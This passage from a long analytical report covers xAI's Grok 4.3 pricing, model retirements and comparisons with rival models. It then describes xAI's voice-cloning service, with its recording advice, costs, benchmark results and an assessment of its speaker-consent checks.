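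Developers complained about both the notice and the price. One, who works on a project called SpeechMap, had just spent time and money moving to Grok 4.1 Fast, a model less than six months old. *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026) quotes the developer's post: "I will never depend on one of your products again." The redirect later removed the risk of a sudden failure, but it did not address the complaint that xAI had left no equally cheap model to move to.

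OpenAI has also given short notice, about two weeks for its February retirements according to Model Radar. xAI has since given longer notice, announcing on 2 September that it would retire an image model on 2 November, with requests going to a cheaper replacement. That is a better precedent for Grok 4.3's customers, though image models are less widely used.

### Moving safely to another model

A redirect is convenient, but it can hide a change in quality or cost because the program receives no error. FlareCanary and Model Radar both promote services that watch for such changes, so they have an interest in stressing the danger. Their practical advice is still sound, and most of it applies equally to a future move away from Grok 4.3:

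1. **Find every use of the old name.** It may appear in test programs, notebooks, cost reports and backup settings as well as the main program.
2. **Keep the model's name in one settings file.** The next change then takes minutes, and going back is just as quick.
3. **Save the old model's answers before the deadline.** Once the redirect starts, a test that sends the old name is measuring the new model.
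4. **Choose the new model and its reasoning effort explicitly.** For Grok 4.3, the same test cases should run at two or more levels, with a note of accuracy, waiting time and tokens.
5. **Start with a small share of real requests.** If 5 per cent of customer emails go to the new model for a week, any problem affects few people.
6. **Compare a real bill with the company's own cost figures.** A report that multiplies tokens by the old model's price will be wrong after a redirect. An alert for a rising cost per request will catch what an alert for errors misses.

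Some programs switch to a cheap backup model when their main one is overloaded. If the main model was Grok 4.3 and the backup was Grok 4 Fast, both names now lead to Grok 4.3, so the program has no backup. A backup model from a different supplier would be safer.

The shop sorting emails could also use the non-reasoning version of Grok 4.1 Fast through Microsoft. xAI retired the model, but Microsoft's catalogue still listed it after Grok 4.6 came out in August. Microsoft labels its Grok models as previews, so this is more a way to gain time than a permanent solution.

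### How Grok 4.3 compares with its rivals on price

At launch, Grok 4.3 was among the cheapest models of its quality. Artificial Analysis found no model that both scored higher on its index and cost less to run. This was partly because Grok 4.3 generated less output than most leading models, though more than Grok 4.20 did.

The leading American models cost several times as much as Grok 4.3. In July, Artificial Analysis put the price of Grok 4.5 more than 60 per cent below those of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and Grok 4.3 is cheaper than Grok 4.5. The July prices in the table come from PitchBook's *Anthropic is winning on value not price* (2026), and the September prices come from xAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026). The last column shows what PitchBook's standard job of 60,000 input and 12,000 output tokens would cost on each model.

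| Model | Date of price | Input | Output | Standard job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | April to November | $1.25 | $2.50 | $0.11 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | July | $1.00 | $6.00 | $0.13 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | July | $1.25 | $4.25 | $0.13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | July | $2.00 | $12.00 | $0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July | $5.00 | $25.00 | $0.60 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | $5.00 | $30.00 | $0.66 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | September | $4.00 | $20.00 | $0.48 |
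| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | $10.00 | $50.00 | $1.20 |

If xAI's table is right, OpenAI cut its price for GPT-5.6 Sol by a fifth for input and a third for output between July and September. But Anthropic's best model has become very expensive. Grok 4.3 still costs less than most comparable models. In late November, Artificial Analysis put the median price of those models at $2 for input and $10 for output.

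The stronger challenge comes from a Chinese model released in the summer, DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731. It costs $0.14 for input and $0.27 for output, about a ninth of Grok 4.3's rates. According to Willison, it scored 50 on the Intelligence Index when Grok 4.3 stood at 38. On the firm's chart, it cost roughly $0.028 per task. After its release, Grok 4.3 had a rival that was both better and cheaper.

DeepSeek V4 Flash would cost about $50 a month for the shop's 300,000 emails. That is less than the $75 the shop paid for Grok 4.1 Fast, and a ninth of the $450 it pays after the redirect. The shop should at least test DeepSeek's model if it is willing to send customers' emails to whichever company runs the model.

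Other Chinese models are less of a bargain. Kimi K2.6 cost more per task in July than Grok 4.5, and its successor, Kimi K3, cost $0.84 per task in August, the same as Grok 4.6.

### When a cheap model is the expensive choice

Token prices matter less when mistakes are costly. PitchBook's analysis also counts $17 for each failed task. On its standard job, Grok 4.3 costs about $0.50 less than Claude Opus 4.8. At $17 per failure, the dearer model pays for itself if it prevents one failure in every 34 jobs:

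17 / (0.60 − 0.105) ≈ 34

The same calculation can favour Grok. It costs about nine cents more than DeepSeek V4 Flash on this job, so it would have to prevent only one failure in roughly 180 to make up the difference.

A lender can put in its own figures. If a solicitor needs two hours to sort out a missed clause in a loan agreement, even a small difference in accuracy matters more than any difference in token price. The shop can choose a model by token price, because a colleague can move a misfiled email in a few seconds.

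The calculation assumes that all the models use the same number of tokens, which they don't. It also assumes that somebody notices every failure. A buyer therefore needs a failure rate from its own test cases before the result is much use.

### What Grok's successors cost

xAI's low prices did not carry over to its next models. Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 all cost $2 for input and $6 for output, the original price of Grok 4.20. Compared with Grok 4.3, that is 60 per cent more for input and 140 per cent more for output. All three also have half its context window, and their prices still double for long prompts.

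The price increase is largest for cached input, which costs $0.20 on Grok 4.3 but $0.50 on Grok 4.6 and 4.7. The loan agreement that cost $0.0675 to read with Grok 4.3 would cost $0.112 with Grok 4.7. A second question, with the agreement cached, would cost $0.037 instead of $0.015.

A model with a higher price per token can still cost less to run if it uses fewer tokens. xAI makes this argument for Grok 4.5, saying in its Amazon marketplace listing that the model uses tokens about twice as efficiently as comparable leading models. Artificial Analysis's figures support the general claim. It measured about 14,000 output tokens per task for Grok 4.5, over 60 per cent fewer than for Claude Opus 4.8, and a total cost of $0.31.

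Those figures also allow a rough comparison with Grok 4.3:

1. At $6 per million, 14,000 output tokens cost $0.084.
2. The remaining $0.226 must have been for input.
3. At Grok 4.3's rates, the same output would cost $0.035. The same input would cost between $0.09 and $0.15, depending on how much of it came from the cache.
4. The total would be between $0.13 and $0.19.

Grok 4.3 would be cheaper per task unless it needed about 1.7 to 2.5 times as many tokens as Grok 4.5. It could need that many on long agent tasks, where a weaker model may try several approaches before one works. That is unlikely when the model only has to read a contract and answer a question, because the contract is the same length for both models.

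The later models lost much of Grok 4.5's efficiency. The table gives Artificial Analysis's cost per task as the firm or others reported it. Grok 4.3 doesn't have *xhigh*, an effort level above high.

| Index version | Model and effort | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | Grok 4.5 | $0.31 |
| 4.1.1 | Grok 4.6 | $0.84 |
| 4.3.2 | Grok 4.6, high | $1.86 |
| 4.3.2 | Grok 4.7, high | about $2.73 |
| 4.3.2 | Grok 4.7, xhigh | $3.74 |
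| 5.0.2 | Grok 4.6, xhigh | $4.68 |
| 5.0.1 | Grok 4.7, xhigh | $7.77 |

Most of the increase from top to bottom reflects harder tests, so models are comparable only on the same or slightly different versions. Digital Matters' *Grok 4.7* (2026) reported that Grok 4.7 cost 47 per cent more per task than Grok 4.6 at the same effort, because it generated far more output. The gap was 66 per cent on version 5, based on the firm's own page, Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6*, and a second-hand figure from RGB's *What xAI actually builds*.

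The step from Grok 4.5 to Grok 4.6 was even larger. Artificial Analysis reported a gain of five index points in August, but the cost per task was 2.7 times as high as in July. A small part of the increase in cost may come from the cached rate. The August report lists this rate as $0.30 for Grok 4.5 and $0.50 for Grok 4.6, although the July report gave $0.50 for Grok 4.5.

Grok 4.5 therefore looks like the best value of the three successors for a company that wants a better agent than Grok 4.3 at a modest price, and is worth testing before the newest model. For a company that only needs a model to read documents, upgrading may not help, since neither Grok 4.5 nor Grok 4.6 beat Grok 4.3 on Vals AI's credit agreement test.

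### Whether Grok 4.3 will stay on sale

Grok 4.3 was still on sale at its launch price in late November 2026. That month, the price comparison site ModelCompare listed 33 offers from cloud companies and resellers. Nearly all were priced at $1.25 and $2.50. Venice AI, at $1.42 and $2.83, was about 13 per cent more expensive.

The offers differ in more than price. Microsoft's version accepts 200,000 tokens of context and returns at most about 8,200 tokens per answer. The output limit is plenty for a contract summary but too low for a long report, particularly if reasoning counts towards it.

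xAI now steers developers to Grok 4.7 instead. The most useful guide to how long Grok 4.3 has left may be how long its predecessors lasted on the API:

| Model | Reached the API | Time until 15 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | April 2025 | 13 months |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 10 months |
| Grok 4 Fast | September 2025 | 8 months |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | November 2025 | 6 months |

In early December, Grok 4.3 had been available for seven months, longer than Grok 4.1 Fast was. If it lasts as long as Grok 3 did, xAI will retire it around June 2027. This estimate is rough because it is based on four models that xAI retired on the same day, but a company starting a two-year project should expect to change models at least once.

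Amazon's commitment to keep Grok 4.3 until at least 15 June 2027 gives buyers more assurance than xAI's log, which lists no end date. The standard price is the same, so a company that can manage without xAI's server-side tools could buy from Amazon for that commitment alone.

### Why xAI may have charged so little

The reason for Grok 4.3's price affects whether xAI is likely to offer such a price again. Four explanations are plausible, and more than one could be true. What xAI and its owner have said and done is on record, but the link to the price is inference.

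**Winning developers** is the explanation closest to xAI's own sales pitch. *SpaceXAI's newest AI model Grok 4.5 dramatically undercuts Anthropic and OpenAI* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that when Grok 4.5 came out, Musk said its ability, speed and lower cost together made it competitive. xAI later advertised Grok 4.7 as "half the price of comparable models". A company that enters a market late and without the best model has an obvious reason to compete on price.

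The events of May fit this explanation less well. A company trying to win developers' loyalty wouldn't normally withdraw its cheapest models with nine days' notice. xAI also charged more as soon as it had a stronger model. This suggests that it aims to undercut models of similar quality, and that Grok 4.3 was cheap partly because it was weaker than the leading models.

**Spare computing capacity** is the best-documented explanation for the low price. On 6 May, six days after Grok 4.3 reached the API, Anthropic announced it would rent all of Colossus 1, one of xAI's large data centres. Musk said xAI had already moved its training to the larger Colossus 2. Anthropic later booked capacity in Colossus 2 as well, and Google also became a customer, according to Willison.

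SpaceX gave the terms in its S-1, the document a company files in the United States before first selling shares to the public. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June 2026 while the capacity came into use. Either side can end the agreements with 90 days' notice. SpaceX also describes using its computing resources for its own products, such as the coming Grok 5, while renting "select compute capacity" to others.

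It would take an enormous number of Grok requests to earn as much. Artificial Analysis's blended price for Grok 4.3 is $0.64 per million tokens:

1. $1.25 billion / $0.64 ≈ 1.95 billion, so xAI would have to sell 1.95 billion lots of a million tokens each month.
2. One customer using xAI's full limit of ten million tokens a minute, day and night, gets through 432,000 such lots in 30 days.
3. 1.95 billion / 432,000 ≈ 4,500 customers.

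The calculation compares only income, because the machines Anthropic rents might not have been able to serve that many requests. But it gives an idea of how attractive the lease was compared with selling cheap tokens.

The timing also fits, because xAI set the price of Grok 4.3 when it had spare machines and charged more for Grok 4.5 in July, after Anthropic had begun to use them. If the spare machines made the low price possible, it depended on temporary conditions. Using a machine for Grok now means giving up the rent another company would pay for it. This might also explain why xAI retired its old models in a hurry, since it sent the notice the night before the Anthropic announcement. Willison wondered whether those models had been running in Colossus 1, but this remains a guess.

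**A smaller model** would cost less to run. Musk said that Grok 4.5 has 1.5 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and is three times the size of its predecessor. If he meant Grok 4.3, then Grok 4.3 has about 500 billion parameters, and Grok 4.5's higher price would partly reflect higher running costs.

Model size doesn't explain the price cut from Grok 4.20 to Grok 4.3, because xAI reduced Grok 4.20 to the same price at about the same time, even though its size hadn't changed. xAI also built Grok 4.7 on a larger base model than Grok 4.6 without raising the price. Costs probably set a lower limit on what xAI can charge, while competition has more influence on the actual price.

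**Weak demand** could also have led xAI to cut prices. The leases show that xAI had more capacity than it chose to use for Grok, but that may be because too few customers wanted Grok or because xAI had built more than any demand would have justified. When the Anthropic deal became public, some people took it as a sign that xAI was giving up on its own models. Willison called this a misconception because xAI was keeping Colossus 2 for its own work, but Anthropic later booked capacity there too, which weakens that argument. Figures for Grok's paid usage before and after 30 April would be much better evidence of demand than the leases.

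The most convincing explanation for the low price is that xAI had enough spare capacity to afford it and wanted to win developers. If so, xAI's next main model is more likely to cost $2 and $6 again than $1.25 and $2.50. That could change if Anthropic gave its 90 days' notice, which would leave xAI with a lot of capacity to fill.

A company building on Grok 4.3 should therefore check that its plans would still work at the successors' rates. At the same token use, a $1,000 monthly token bill would rise to at least $1,600, and could reach $2,500 if nearly all of it is for cached input. Moving to Grok 4.7 could raise the bill further because of the extra output.

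## Making and using a cloned voice

Custom Voices works without Grok 4.3. xAI's text to speech service accepts text from any source, and a separate series of models called Grok Voice handles live conversation. A publisher could have a cloned voice read a news summary written by Grok 4.3 or a script written by a journalist. xAI currently offers cloning only in the United States, excluding Illinois.

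### How voice cloning works

The older way to copy a voice is *fine-tuning*, which means training an existing speech model further on recordings of one person. *Collecting, Curating, and Annotating Good Quality Speech deepfake dataset for Famous Figures* (2025) used one to three hours of speech per person for this. According to *DS-TTS* (2025), a model fine-tuned on much less audio tends to *overfit*, which means it learns the particular recordings too closely and handles new sentences badly.

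Newer systems use *zero-shot* cloning, which needs only one short sample of the speaker. Nearly all the training happens beforehand, on many other people's voices. One openly available model, OmniVoice, learned from 581,000 hours of speech and supports over 600 languages, according to *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR* (2026). A model like this can already produce a huge range of voices, so a clip of three to ten seconds is enough to indicate which one to produce, without changing the model.

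*Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (2026) describes two ways for the clip to steer the model, and combines them:

1. The system converts the clip into the compressed form of audio that the model works with and places it in front of the speech to be generated. The model then produces the new speech as a continuation of the clip.
2. The system also calculates a speaker embedding from the clip and uses it to adjust all of the new speech.

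The first method helps explain why a clone can pick up more than the voice. If the clip has an echo, the most natural continuation has one too. VALL-E, an influential early model of this kind, preserved the speaker's emotion and the sound of the surroundings.

xAI hasn't described how its own cloning works. Its announcement explains how to make a voice and how xAI checks the speaker, but not the model behind it. xAI creates a voice in under two minutes and sets no minimum length for the clip, which strongly suggests zero-shot cloning, perhaps with some brief fine-tuning. A little more is public about live conversation. LiveKit's *Introducing the Grok Voice Agent API in partnership with xAI* describes a single model that takes in speech and produces speech, without separate programs to transcribe the caller and read out the answer. LiveKit is a business partner of xAI, so this is not an outside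 analysis.

### From the recording to the voice ID

Most customers make a voice by hand in xAI's console:

1. The speaker reads a short passphrase aloud as part of an identity check.
2. The speaker records the voice sample.
3. xAI checks that the same person made both recordings and creates the voice.
4. The developer opens the menu on the new voice's card and copies its *voice ID*, a code of eight letters and digits.
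5. The developer's program sends the ID with each request for speech.

A text to speech request can be as short as this:

```json
{
  "text": "Your new kettle lid is on its way.",
  "voice_id": "abc123xy",
  "language": "en"
}
```

xAI returns an audio file. For longer texts, the program can use streaming so that playback can start early. For live conversation, the program gives the same ID when it opens the session.

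xAI says cloned voices have all the features of its built-in ones, including speech in other languages and *speech tags*. These are short marks in the text that make the voice laugh, sigh, whisper or slow down. A company that plans to use a clone in Spanish should have a native speaker listen to it first, because a good English clone may still have an odd accent.

Each team can have up to 30 custom voices. xAI's guide to Custom Voices, last updated on 15 October 2026, tells customers who need more to contact the company. Only customers with an enterprise contract can create voices through the API. An app that let parents record bedtime stories in their own voices would therefore need an enterprise contract and a higher limit.

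Custom voices are private to the team that made them, but a program with the team's API key can list the voices and download the original recordings. Some speakers may not expect such broad access, so anyone who agrees to have their voice cloned, such as a chief executive, should know who has the key.

Deleting a voice also deletes its recording. Any program that still uses the voice's ID then gets an error, but audio files the company has already saved are unaffected. A developer can change a voice's name and description but not its audio, so correcting a bad recording means making a new voice. The safest order is to create the replacement, test it, switch the program to the new ID and then delete the old voice. A team that already has 30 voices has to delete one before it can create the replacement.

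Companies that don't need a particular person's voice can use xAI's *Voice Library*. It launched alongside Custom Voices with more than 80 ready-made voices in 28 languages, according to The Decoder's *xAI's new Custom Voices feature*. The review site TechStackups found no way to filter the voices by accent, so choosing a Scottish or Texan one could require listening to many samples.

### How long the recording should be

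xAI gives several different lengths, which refer to different things:

| Length | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| A few seconds | The amount of audio xAI advertises as enough for a clone |
| About a minute | The recording xAI's announcement asks for |
| 90 to 120 seconds | The length xAI recommends for the best result |
| 120 seconds | The maximum |
| Under two minutes | The time xAI takes to create the voice |

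xAI's *Grok Voice*, a product page, adds "under a minute" to the list. None of these figures contradicts the others. A few seconds are enough to show what a person sounds like, but they contain little of how that person asks a question, stresses a word or pauses. xAI warns that a clip of less than 30 seconds may lack detail.

The best recording length is 90 to 115 seconds, which leaves a small margin because xAI rejects anything over 120 seconds instead of trimming it. At an ordinary speaking rate of 150 words a minute, this is about 225 to 290 words.

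### Making a good recording

The clone copies the faults of the recording as well as the voice:

| Recording | Result in the cloned voice | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A room with bare walls | Echo | A small room with soft furnishings |
| A fan or air conditioning running | Background noise | Switching everything off first |
| No pop filter | Thumps on "p" and "b" | A pop filter in front of the microphone |
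| Phone earbuds | Noise | A good USB or studio microphone |
| A flat reading | Flat speech, whatever the text | Speaking with expression |
| A heavily compressed file, such as a low-quality MP3 | Compression faults | An uncompressed WAV file |

The flat reading is the easiest mistake to miss because the recording can still sound clear. *Rethinking Post-Training for Expressive Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech* (2026) addresses this problem with extra training that makes a model take the speaker's identity from the clip and the delivery from the text. In listening tests, the resulting speech depended less on how expressive the clip was. xAI still tells speakers in its guide that the clone will match the expressiveness of their recording.

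The sample should also resemble the intended use. For a customer service line, xAI suggests recording greetings, troubleshooting steps and goodbyes. For an audiobook, it suggests reading a few paragraphs of prose at the finished book's pace. Since creating voices is free, a narrator could make a calm clone for the description and a livelier one for the dialogue.

xAI recommends a sample rate of 24 kHz, meaning 24,000 measurements of the sound per second, and reduces anything higher to that rate, so expensive equipment has limited benefits. A two-minute mono WAV file at that rate and the usual 16 bits per sample is only about 5.8 megabytes.

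A second or third attempt is often worthwhile. OpenAI, which has a similar service, warns that small differences between samples can change the quality of the voice and advises customers to try several.

### What the speech costs

xAI charges for text to speech by the character, including spaces and punctuation. It raised the price soon after launch. Devicebase (2026), a product database, has a copy of the launch announcement from 17 April with a price of $4.20 per million characters. The same announcement on the company's own site, xAI's *Grok Speech to Text and Text to Speech APIs* (2026), now has a price of $15 but still carries the April date. The change came by mid-June at the latest.

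For a book of 500,000 characters:

- At $4.20 per million: 0.5 × $4.20 = $2.10
- At $15 per million: 0.5 × $15.00 = $7.50

The price is now about 3.6 times as high, but it is still low for a whole book. Artificial Analysis assumes about 825 characters per minute of speech, so 500,000 characters make roughly ten hours of audio, which costs about 74 cents an hour. The publisher pays again for every passage it regenerates to correct a mistake. Cloudflare lists a limit of 15,000 characters per request, so the book would need at least 34 requests. Splitting the text between paragraphs makes changes in tone less noticeable.

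Live conversation is charged by the minute and costs much more:

| | Price per minute | Price per hour |
|---|---|---|
| At launch in December 2025, and with Grok Voice 1.0 | $0.05 | $3.00 |
| Grok Voice 2.0 and 3.0 | $0.08 | $4.80 |

xAI announced the first rate with the original service, and TUN, a news site for students, reported the same rate for Grok Voice 1.0 in April. A shop with 1,000 six-minute calls a month has 100 hours of conversation, so its bill would have risen from $300 to $480.

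Developers can request "grok-voice-latest" instead of naming a version. On 5 August xAI switched that name from Grok Voice 1.0 to 2.0. Programs that used it kept working, but each minute cost 60 per cent more, an increase some customers may not have expected.

For its phone line, the shop can generate a fixed greeting once with text to speech and play the file to every caller instead of using the live service. Generating a 200-character greeting costs $0.003.

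### What Grok Voice 2.0 and 3.0 changed

The new versions mainly improved how Grok takes part in a conversation. The scores below come from Artificial Analysis, as reported in xAI's *Introducing Grok Voice 2.0* and *Introducing Grok Voice 3.0* (2026), and in the press.

| Test | Voice 1.0 (April) | Voice 2.0 (July) | Voice 3.0 (October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about spoken questions (Big Bench Audio) | 97.1% | 97.2% | 98.5% |
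| Handling pauses and interruptions (Full Duplex Bench) | 77.8% | 95.1% | 97.0% |
| Support calls with accents and noise (τ-Voice) | 52.1% | 56.5% | 71.6% |
| Overall index, as published in July | 75.7 | 82.9 | – |
| Overall index, as published in October | – | 81.3 | 86.9 |

Version 2.0 most improved how Grok handles pauses and interruptions. Grok is now less likely to start talking over a caller who stops to find an order number. Version 2.0 also cut the average wait before Grok speaks from 1.25 to 0.70 seconds. xAI says it trained the model to use shorter sentences and ask one question at a time.

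Version 3.0 improved most on difficult support calls, though Artificial Analysis may have changed that test between July and October. It also appears to have changed the overall index, since version 2.0's score fell from 82.9 to 81.3. Version 1.0's score of 75.7 and version 3.0's 86.9 are therefore not directly comparable.

Listeners also compared the models in blind calls, which gave version 3.0 an Elo rating of 1070 and version 2.0 a rating of 1011. Under the Elo formula, that gap means people should prefer version 3.0 about 58 per cent of the time.

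Grok Voice 3.0 had the highest overall score in October. *Grok Voice 3.0 from SpaceXSI outscores OpenAI and Google* (Riley, 2026) puts OpenAI's GPT-Live-1 second, with 83.2, but still ahead on the support calls, with 74.5 per cent. A task in the spoken reasoning test cost about 2.5 cents with Grok and 3 cents with GPT-Live-1.

Riley also repeats xAI's claim that Grok answers about 20,000 calls a day for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, and resolves roughly 70 per cent of them without human help. That share may include callers who gave up.

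None of the scores measures how closely a clone resembles its speaker. A voice ID keeps working when the model changes, but the voice may sound different, so someone should listen to it again after each switch. Requesting "grok-voice-3.0" by name prevents an unexpected switch, but perhaps only for a while, since xAI deprecated version 2.0 eleven weeks after releasing it, according to its log.

### Independent tests of xAI's voices

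xAI did very well in early listening tests. In May, TechStackups' *Best Text-To-Speech Model in 2026* compared 16 services blind, on dialogue, narration, sentences that mix languages, and expressive speech. xAI won on both quality and price. In June, Artificial Analysis had it fifth of 84 models, with an Elo rating of 1200, only 24 points behind the leader.

By August xAI had dropped to 27th of 92 in Artificial Analysis' *Speech Arena Leaderboard*. Its rating had fallen by 99 points to 1101, while eight other models rated in both months moved by 23 points at most. New competitors could have lowered xAI's rank, but they can't explain the fall in its rating. Chance is not a good explanation either, because the August rating has a margin of error of 19 points.

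xAI's entry had only 561 votes, while other models released in March had between about 1,500 and 2,100. According to its *Text to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis generates new samples and restarts the voting when a company makes a significant update to a model. It may have done this for xAI's entry, either because the model changed or because the company chose different voices. The August score is the better guide to the current service, but it isn't settled.

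These rankings also used xAI's built-in voices. A company can choose excellent speakers and perfect recordings for those, but a clone depends on the customer's own recording. Artificial Analysis runs a second comparison, the *Controlled Voice Arena*, in which every model clones the same eight professionally recorded English voices. Its results are more relevant to someone who wants a clone.

*RVCBench* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 open voice cloning models with 225 speakers under realistic conditions and found systematic weaknesses, which suggests caution about cloning in general. It didn't test xAI's system, but customers often record in the same kind of conditions.

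Voices affected by disorders are harder to clone. In Acoustical Society of America's *AI Voices Are Easier to Understand than Human Voices*, researchers used a commercial system to clone the voices of twelve people from about a minute of speech each. Six had healthy voices and six had *dysphonia*, which makes a voice rough, strained or breathy. The system copied the healthy voices well but was less successful with the others. xAI suggests that people who have lost the ability to speak could use a clone, but they would need to have recorded their voice before it deteriorated, partly because xAI's identity check requires them to read aloud.

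### Measuring a clone

Researchers usually check a clone with two measurements, both described in *Selective Classifier-free Guidance for Zero-shot Text-to-speech* (2025). The first compares the speaker embeddings of the real and cloned voices using *cosine similarity*:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are the two lists of numbers. The top of the formula multiplies each pair of numbers and adds up the results. The bottom multiplies the lengths of the two lists, where the length is the square root of the sum of the squares. Real embeddings are long, but two short lists, (3, 4) and (4, 3), show the method:

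1. 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24
2. Each list has a length of √(9 + 16) = 5
3. 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96

A score of 1 means the lists point in exactly the same direction. Different programs give different scores for the same pair of voices, so clones' scores are comparable only if they come from the same program.

The second measurement is the *word error rate*. A speech recognition program transcribes the clone's speech, and the tester counts the words that are missing, added or wrong. Six errors in a 300-word script give a rate of 2 per cent. Some of the errors may be the transcription program's mistakes.

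A clone can do well on both measurements and still sound dull. The simplest extra check is to have the speaker record a few new sentences, generate the same sentences with the clone, and play both versions, unlabelled, to people who know the speaker. The sentences should include the names, prices and order codes that the voice will read in practice, because these are common sources of mistakes.

### How xAI compares with ElevenLabs, OpenAI and open models

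ElevenLabs, which specialises in synthetic speech, is the obvious alternative. It also clones voices from a short sample, as Sacra's *ElevenLabs wins with voice quality* describes, and its library of over 11,000 voices is far larger than xAI's. The table uses Artificial Analysis's August 2026 prices and its ratings of each company's standard voices from the same month.

| Model | Elo rating | Price per million characters | Cost of a 500,000-character book |
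|---|---|---|---|
| Simba 3.2, the leader | 1229 | $10 | $5.00 |
| ElevenLabs, Eleven v3 | 1173 | $100 | $50.00 |
| Fish Audio S2 Pro, the best open model | 1123 | $15 | $7.50 |
| OpenAI, TTS-1 HD | 1102 | $30 | $15.00 |
| xAI | 1101 | $15 | $7.50 |
| OpenAI, TTS-1 | 1083 | $15 | $7.50 |
| ElevenLabs, Flash v2.5 | 1081 | $50 | $25.00 |

Listeners will probably prefer Eleven v3 to xAI about 60 per cent of the time. For a single audiobook, that may well be worth another $42.50. For a company generating 100 million characters a month, ElevenLabs would cost $10,000 and xAI $1,500, so xAI looks much more attractive. The ranking has changed since August, and ElevenLabs has released newer v4 models, which appear in Artificial Analysis' *Best Provider Voice Text to Speech (TTS) Models*.

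OpenAI's voice cloning is harder to access. Only customers approved by its sales team can have voices cloned from recordings. Each organisation is limited to 20 voices, and each sample to 60 seconds. OpenAI's instructions for cloned voices use a newer model than the ones in the table, so the prices may differ. In live conversation with GPT-Live, its cloned voices support only English accents.

OpenAI does let all its API customers create a voice without a recording, from a written description such as a calm adult with a warm tone and an American accent. An organisation can have 100 of these voices. They work only in GPT-Live, so they are no use for an audiobook, but a shop that wants a distinctive voice for its phone line may not need to clone anyone's.

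Open models give a company the most control. It can run the model on its own machines, keep the recordings there and make as many voices as it likes. But it has to provide the hardware and technical staff, and check for itself that each speaker has agreed. Fish Audio S2 Pro costs the same as xAI through its maker's API and had a slightly higher rating in August, so a company with the right staff has good reason to test both.

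## Checking that the speaker has consented

xAI runs two checks on anyone who makes a cloned voice in its console. They are reasonable evidence that the speaker took part. However, xAI hasn't published figures on how often the checks fail, and its instructions for enterprise customers who upload a recording don't mention any check.

### What the two checks show

In the first check, the speaker reads a phrase aloud. Speech recognition software transcribes it live and compares the words with the phrase xAI asked for. In the second check, xAI compares the speaker embedding of that clip with that of the full recording.

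The service needs both checks. The live phrase shows that somebody was present, but not that the longer recording is of their voice. The comparison checks that both recordings are of the same person, but on its own it would accept any two clips of that person, even if they didn't know about them.

Neither check shows what the speaker agreed to. The example phrase in xAI's announcement is "My voice is my key", which doesn't mention cloning or permission. If the real phrases are similar, a receptionist could read one without realising that her employer plans to use her voice on its phone line for years.

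### How software compares two voices

The usual measure is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, which researchers also use to judge how good a clone is. *Audio Avatar Fingerprinting* describes a common method in which the software averages the embeddings of one or more verified recordings of a person, then compares a new clip's embedding with that average.

A high score means the voices are alike. To give a yes or no answer, the software uses a *threshold*, the lowest score it accepts as a match. Any threshold can lead to a *false acceptance*, which treats two different people as one, or a *false rejection*, which turns away a genuine speaker.

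The following scores are invented. They come from ten pairs of recordings by the same person and ten pairs by different people:

- Same person: 0.52, 0.58, 0.63, 0.66, 0.69, 0.72, 0.74, 0.77, 0.81, 0.85
- Different people: 0.08, 0.15, 0.21, 0.28, 0.33, 0.39, 0.44, 0.51, 0.57, 0.64

| Threshold | False acceptances | False rejections |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 0.58 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
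| 0.70 | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.70 keeps out every impostor but turns away half of the genuine speakers. At 0.58, both error rates are 10 per cent. Researchers call this the *equal error rate* and often use it to compare systems, but a company doesn't have to choose that threshold. A strict threshold makes sense for voice cloning, because a genuine speaker can record again, while a false acceptance could give someone a copy of another person's voice.

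Real scores can overlap in the same way. *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026) reports that two recordings of the same speaker typically score between 0.6 and 0.8. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) paired each of 220 speakers with the most similar other voice, and the pairs scored 0.6 on average. The two studies may have used different software, but the figures suggest that two people who sound alike can score about as high as one person recorded twice.

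### Whether customers can clone someone else's voice

xAI tells customers that "you can't clone someone else's voice". This can't be literally true, because xAI itself suggests using a clone for a chief executive's speeches, and the employee who sets that up will rarely be the chief executive. xAI presumably means that nobody can clone a voice unless its owner takes part.

The press hasn't tested even this narrower claim. The Decoder attributed it to xAI, while Social Media Today, a trade news site, wrote that the process "isn't foolproof" but gave no example of a failure. To support the claim, xAI would need to publish:

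- its false acceptance and false rejection rates at the threshold it uses
- the number of speakers it tested, including close relatives and others with similar voices
- results for different accents, ages and microphones
- results for synthetic speech as well as human impostors

xAI has published none of these, nor the threshold itself. The test would also have to be large. Suppose xAI wanted to show that it wrongly accepts fewer than one impostor in 1,000. If the true rate were exactly one in 1,000, the chance of 3,000 independent attempts without a single false acceptance would be:

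0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05

If none of 3,000 attempts succeeded, that would therefore be good evidence that the success rate is below one in 1,000, but it wouldn't justify saying that an attempt can't succeed.

A speaker verification model that rejects human impostors may still accept cloned voices. In *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, a leading model wrongly accepted human impostors only 0.01 per cent of the time but often failed to tell good synthetic copies from the real speaker. Such a model measures how similar two voices are, and a clone is meant to sound like the speaker. Detecting synthetic speech is a separate task. xAI may have software for it but hasn't described any.

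Outside researchers may need xAI's permission to run tests. xAI's June 2025 *Terms of Service* for business customers banned tools that "probe, scan or attempt to penetrate or benchmark" its services. xAI has since replaced those terms, so anyone planning a test should read the current ones first.

xAI also says that customers can't clone a voice from an existing recording. This should protect people whose speeches or podcasts are online. It also rules out old family videos as a source for someone who has already lost their voice.

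### The upload route for enterprise customers

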